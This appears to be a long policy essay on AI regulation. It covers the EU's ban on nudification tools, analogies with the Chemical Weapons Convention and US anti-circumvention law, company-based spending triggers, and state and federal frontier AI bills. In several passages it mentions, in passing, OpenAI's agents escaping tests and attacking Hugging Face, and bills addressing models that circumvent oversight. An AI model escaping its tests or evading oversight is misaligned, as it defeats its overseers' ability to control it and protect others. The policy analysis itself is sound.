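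Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cited the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is far too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known the date since July.

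The fines may not deter them much. The maximum is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. An app business with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000 per fine, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would hurt it more, if anyone can enforce the order against a company outside the EU.

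The Commission is also pressing the companies that bring these sites their customers. On the first day it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Pressing these companies may work better than pursuing each app. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found sexualised fakes of eight members, all women, and found another 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. A gateway page generates nothing, so its owner is probably not providing an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

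### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons whose ingredients also have ordinary uses. Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

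The second condition lets inspectors check the first by comparing a laboratory's stated purpose with what it has in store, so they do not have to guess its intentions or take its word. For example, a laboratory that claims to be developing antidotes can explain a few grams of sarin, but not ten tonnes.

The treaty also sets quantity thresholds for chemicals on three lists, called schedules. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the first list, which includes sarin and mustard gas. A plant must generally be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third list, such as phosgene. The lists determine who must report and whom inspectors visit, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, that family of chemicals was on none of the lists. Member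 states added it only in 2019, but the poison was already a chemical weapon because nobody had a permitted purpose for it. Chlorine is still unlisted because too many industries need it, but dropping it on a town is a clear violation.

Using a list to guide inspections, as the chemical treaty does, is better than making it the whole rule. A capability list that nobody has updated misses a new danger, as Anthropic's did with hacking by users. Under the treaty, an outdated list means fewer inspections, but a new poison is still illegal.

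The EU's ban is similarly open-ended, because it names the harm and applies to any technique that produces it. But it can't use quantity to judge purpose, as the treaty does, because one copy of a system can make three images or 3 million, and a copy costs almost nothing. The nearest substitute is to test whether the system produces the output repeatedly, which is reasonable for a product on sale. The treaty also has a standing organisation of inspectors with a right to enter plants. Even so, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, five years after Syria joined.

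### Three tests joined by "or"

Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress passed in 1998, bans trade in tools that break the digital locks on films, games and e-books. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

- Someone "primarily designed or produced" it to break such locks.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from breaking them.
- The seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for breaking them.

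Section 1201's tests cover a tool's design, its actual use and its advertising, so a seller who tones down the advertising can still be liable under the other two. This makes the section much harder to evade than a rule based on stated purpose alone.

It also catches people who have done little harm. The company 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs and argued that its customers were making lawful backups of discs they owned. In 2004 a federal court in California ruled that customers' lawful uses were no defence. The Supreme Court had used almost the opposite reasoning when it ruled in Sony's favour over its video recorder.

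In another case, Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the remote bypassed a lock on the software inside the opener. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because opening one's own garage has no reasonable connection with copyright infringement. The judges added the requirement of such a connection themselves, since it is not in the text of the three tests. In 2010 another appeals court declined to adopt it.

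Congress provided for exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can let people break certain locks, for example so that blind readers can have an e-book read aloud. But these exemptions cover only breaking the lock. Selling a tool for it stays illegal, so a blind reader who is allowed to break the lock may have nowhere to legally buy the software.

### Where to put the "and"

A small calculation shows why the joining words matter. Suppose a regulator has three imperfect tests for image systems, with these invented rates:

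| Test | Harmful systems caught | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Its stated purpose is to make the forbidden images | 50% | 1% |
| It can foreseeably and repeatedly make them | 95% | 40% |
| Its safeguards look inadequate | 80% | 10% |

If the tests err independently, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is enough | 0.5% | 47% |
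| All three are needed | 62% | 0.04% |
| Purpose, or capability with poor safeguards | 12% | 5% |

The last rule has the structure of the EU's ban. A rule that joins all three tests with "or" misses almost no harmful systems, but it bans nearly half the harmless ones, mostly because many of them have the capability. Joining all three with "and" lets a seller escape the ban by rewriting an advertisement. In practice, the tests' errors are correlated, since a seller who lies about the purpose has probably neglected the safeguards too, but the general pattern still holds.

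When a rule joins its tests with "or", meeting any one of them should be enough to justify applying the rule. Advertising a tool as a way to undress strangers in images meets that standard. The ability to draw a naked body does not, so the EU was right to cover tools with that ability only if their safeguards are also poor. Section 1201 covers too much because its tests concern breaking digital locks, which people do for good reasons as well as bad ones. The EU's clauses all refer to the harm itself, a realistic intimate image of a real person who has not agreed to it.

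The EU's structure would be harder to apply to hacking. A general image tool cannot check whether the woman in a photograph has consented, but it can refuse every such request and lose little of value. A programming assistant that refused all security work would deny help to the people who defend networks, so its developer would need a more expensive safeguard, such as verifying users, for its precautions to be both reasonable and adequate.

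## Should duties attach to the company instead?

A rule that combines capability, context and purpose still requires a separate judgment of each AI system. Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal would instead place duties on a developer that spends enough on advanced AI. Those duties would cover all the company's risky activities, whichever model is involved and whether or not anyone outside the company has used it.

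The proposal covers only the most advanced general-purpose AI. It leaves out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and says that some uses will need their own rules.

### What they find wrong with models and uses

Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. o1 improved its answers by reasoning for longer, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. They think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

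They also list awkward questions about what to count. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved version, does the repeated work count? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, does the new model count? Legislators can answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, so the same model could trigger duties in one state but not the other.

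A trigger that names dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them. A trigger based on spending removes that reason, because the company owes the duties whatever its tests find.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign state might steal an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or a developer might quietly drop its safety checks. A developer's capable agent and a weaker model that knows how to make pathogens could also be dangerous together.

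Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against rules on use by citing HB 1709, an unsuccessful Texas bill on high-risk systems. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans or health care. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. This is a fair criticism of HB 1709 but a weaker one of rules on use in general. Colorado's 2026 law, for example, excludes tools that only organise information for a person.

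### The billion-dollar trigger

They offer sample wording for a statute. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means training models on large and varied data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of having them handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A legislature could instead choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

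The definition depends partly on purpose, because only research with a certain aim counts. The word "foreseeable" should stop a company from escaping the definition by describing its work as improving a search engine.

A spending threshold raises its own accounting questions, such as how to treat chips that a company uses for research at night and for customers by day. These should matter less than the questions about compute, because few companies will be near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A company that spends $8 billion a year is over the threshold however it divides the cost of its chips.

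They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, partly because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the institution, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers also keep changing their products, and a flawed model may help to train or monitor the next one. The comparison works well for models that a company runs itself, but less well for open-weight models, which, like pills, leave their maker's control once released.

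### What a covered company would owe

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse particular duties, and say they might disagree with each other about them. The lightest duty they describe is disclosure. Stronger duties would require a written procedure for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection.

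Their disclosure example shows how the approach covers research and internal use. The company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any system it was training, storing or using, along with its tests and precautions. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm.

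If duties attached to the company, nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. This would be useful in cases like Mythos Preview, where the UK AI Security Institute found that a later version with the same name was much better at breaking into networks.

The duty would also have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who resumed testing in July might then have learned of the warning signs from May, but only if the team that noticed them had recognised their importance.

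### Revenue tests in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 partly take this approach. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and owes the heaviest duties.

The main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' parameters from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to also require annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on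 Frontier AI*, July 2026).

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

These laws need a compute clause because revenue doesn't show whether a company develops AI. A supermarket chain can take more than $500 million a year without training any models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids this problem by counting only spending on advanced AI. The states use compute to identify who builds advanced models and revenue to decide which of those developers can bear the heaviest duties. A rich company that keeps every model just below 10²⁶ operations therefore has no duties under these laws.

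Ball and Ramakrishnan think combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the trigger's faults.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped, so its duty to publish a framework that covers internal use did not prevent the attack. Reporting rules may also miss a break-in that injures nobody. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

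### What Congress is considering

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. The table shows the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties or powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $50 million, and more duties above $500 million | Published frameworks, fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft from June, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
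| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that grow with the developer's size | Frameworks, incident reports, outside verifiers | Introduced in July and sent to two House committees, since revised |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care, government power to block a release | Talks stalled in September without a published text |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
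| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| Amodei's outline | Being a frontier laboratory, plus a waiting period for a much stronger model | Risk assessments, outside testing, power to block risky training | A proposal, not a bill |

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the act's frameworks would have to cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible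 Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake".

In July the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill's definitions rest on the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which officials could adjust, and the very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's backers, said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that it works by "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". That test is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, though it seems to supplement the compute threshold rather than replace it.

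The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists "loss of control" without requiring that anyone be hurt, so the definition would probably cover the escape from OpenAI's tests.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the new version as one of three serious bills, with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

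The Senate negotiators chose capability as their trigger. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). This requirement resembles the duty of care in negligence law, but officials could enforce it before any harm occurred. The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

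By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating how a company operates. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of its research. Officials could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of development. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, describe it as forthcoming legislation and are still asking for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,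 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also moved from attaching duties to models towards attaching them to companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tests would apply to models above a compute threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

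His November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A jump in capability would trigger the wait, but the wait would restrict the laboratory's own research.

In most of these proposals, the duties have shifted towards the company faster than the conditions that trigger them have. An evaluator inside a laboratory can examine its security, staff and unreleased systems, but often has a right to be there only because the laboratory has trained a certain kind of model.

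### Developers that a size test misses

Company size is itself a proxy for danger. Using it means assuming that the companies that spend or earn the most produce the most dangerous AI. That may be true when a danger is new, but it becomes less true as others learn to reproduce it. The table compares the two tests.

| Developer | State laws | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company with a model above 10²⁶ | Full duties | Applies |
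| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales | Lighter duties once a model passes 10²⁶ | Applies if it spends or plans to spend over $1 billion in a year |
| Rich company that keeps every model at 9 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Applies if it spends enough |
| Small company with a dangerous model copied by distillation | No duties | Does not apply |
| Government laboratory | No revenue, so no heavy duties | Depends on whether the law covers public bodies |
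| Foreign developer of open-weight models | May apply, but hard to enforce | May apply, but spending is hard to verify |

The second and third rows favour the spending test. The laboratory without sales could be building the world's most capable model, yet it would avoid the states' heaviest duties because it has no revenue.

Small companies are a serious problem for both. Suppose a leading model takes $1 billion of computing to train. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, which is one of the estimates in the section on compute, a second developer could match the model for about $330 million after one year and $37 million after three. That developer could then have a model as capable as the one that had worried everyone three years before, while spending less than a twentieth of the amount that triggers the duties.

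Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread this widely. They reply that the leading companies would still need special rules, because new dangers would appear at those companies first. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. A lower threshold might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such models. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of the best models.

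This reply is honest, but the problem may arise soon if Cheng and colleagues are right about how quickly models like Mythos Preview will spread. A size test would cover the company that discovered the danger but might miss many of the developers that reproduced it.

They have a stronger reply to the objection that companies could split themselves up to stay below the threshold. A developer that divided $3 billion of research spending equally among four subsidiaries would leave each with $750 million, which is below the threshold. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and there are so few firms at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. SB 53 likewise counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own.

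Company-based duties are harder to apply when several researchers leave to start an independent company. Nobody controls both firms, and the new one may spend very little at first, even though its founders may know how to train a powerful model cheaply. The old company would have a duty to protect its algorithmic secrets, but the new one would have no duties until it grew.

Foreign developers and state laboratories mainly raise problems of jurisdiction, which a different trigger would not solve. An American regulator can put pressure on a foreign company that sells access in the United States or signs contracts with American hosts, but it can do little to a company that only uploads its model's parameters, and less to a foreign military laboratory. A capability test still has one advantage here, because anyone can test an open-weight model without seeing its developer's accounts.

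### A different threshold for each duty

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should govern advanced AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise legislators to decide what a rule should achieve, then choose a threshold that fits. They mention training compute and the number of users as possible measures. They also want lawmakers to be able to change a threshold's value and to replace the measure if it stops working.

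This advice conflicts with using company size to decide whether any duty applies. Research spending is a good trigger for rules on insider threats, internal use and company-wide safety procedures, because these concern how a large laboratory runs. It is a poor trigger for the duty to protect a dangerous model's parameters. Thieves can steal a copy from a small hosting company as well as from a large developer, so that duty should depend on the model's capability. For reports of harm to the public, the number of users may be a better trigger than spending or capability, since a cheap chatbot with 50 million users can injure many people.

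Separate thresholds would require a company to check several tests instead of one, and would give a small regulator more to enforce and update. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that legislators will find it easier to keep track of a few large companies than of rapidly changing models. They also allow for duties on particular models within a company-wide regime, so a legislature could adopt their trigger for the largest developers and still require a small company to secure a model that can take over a network.
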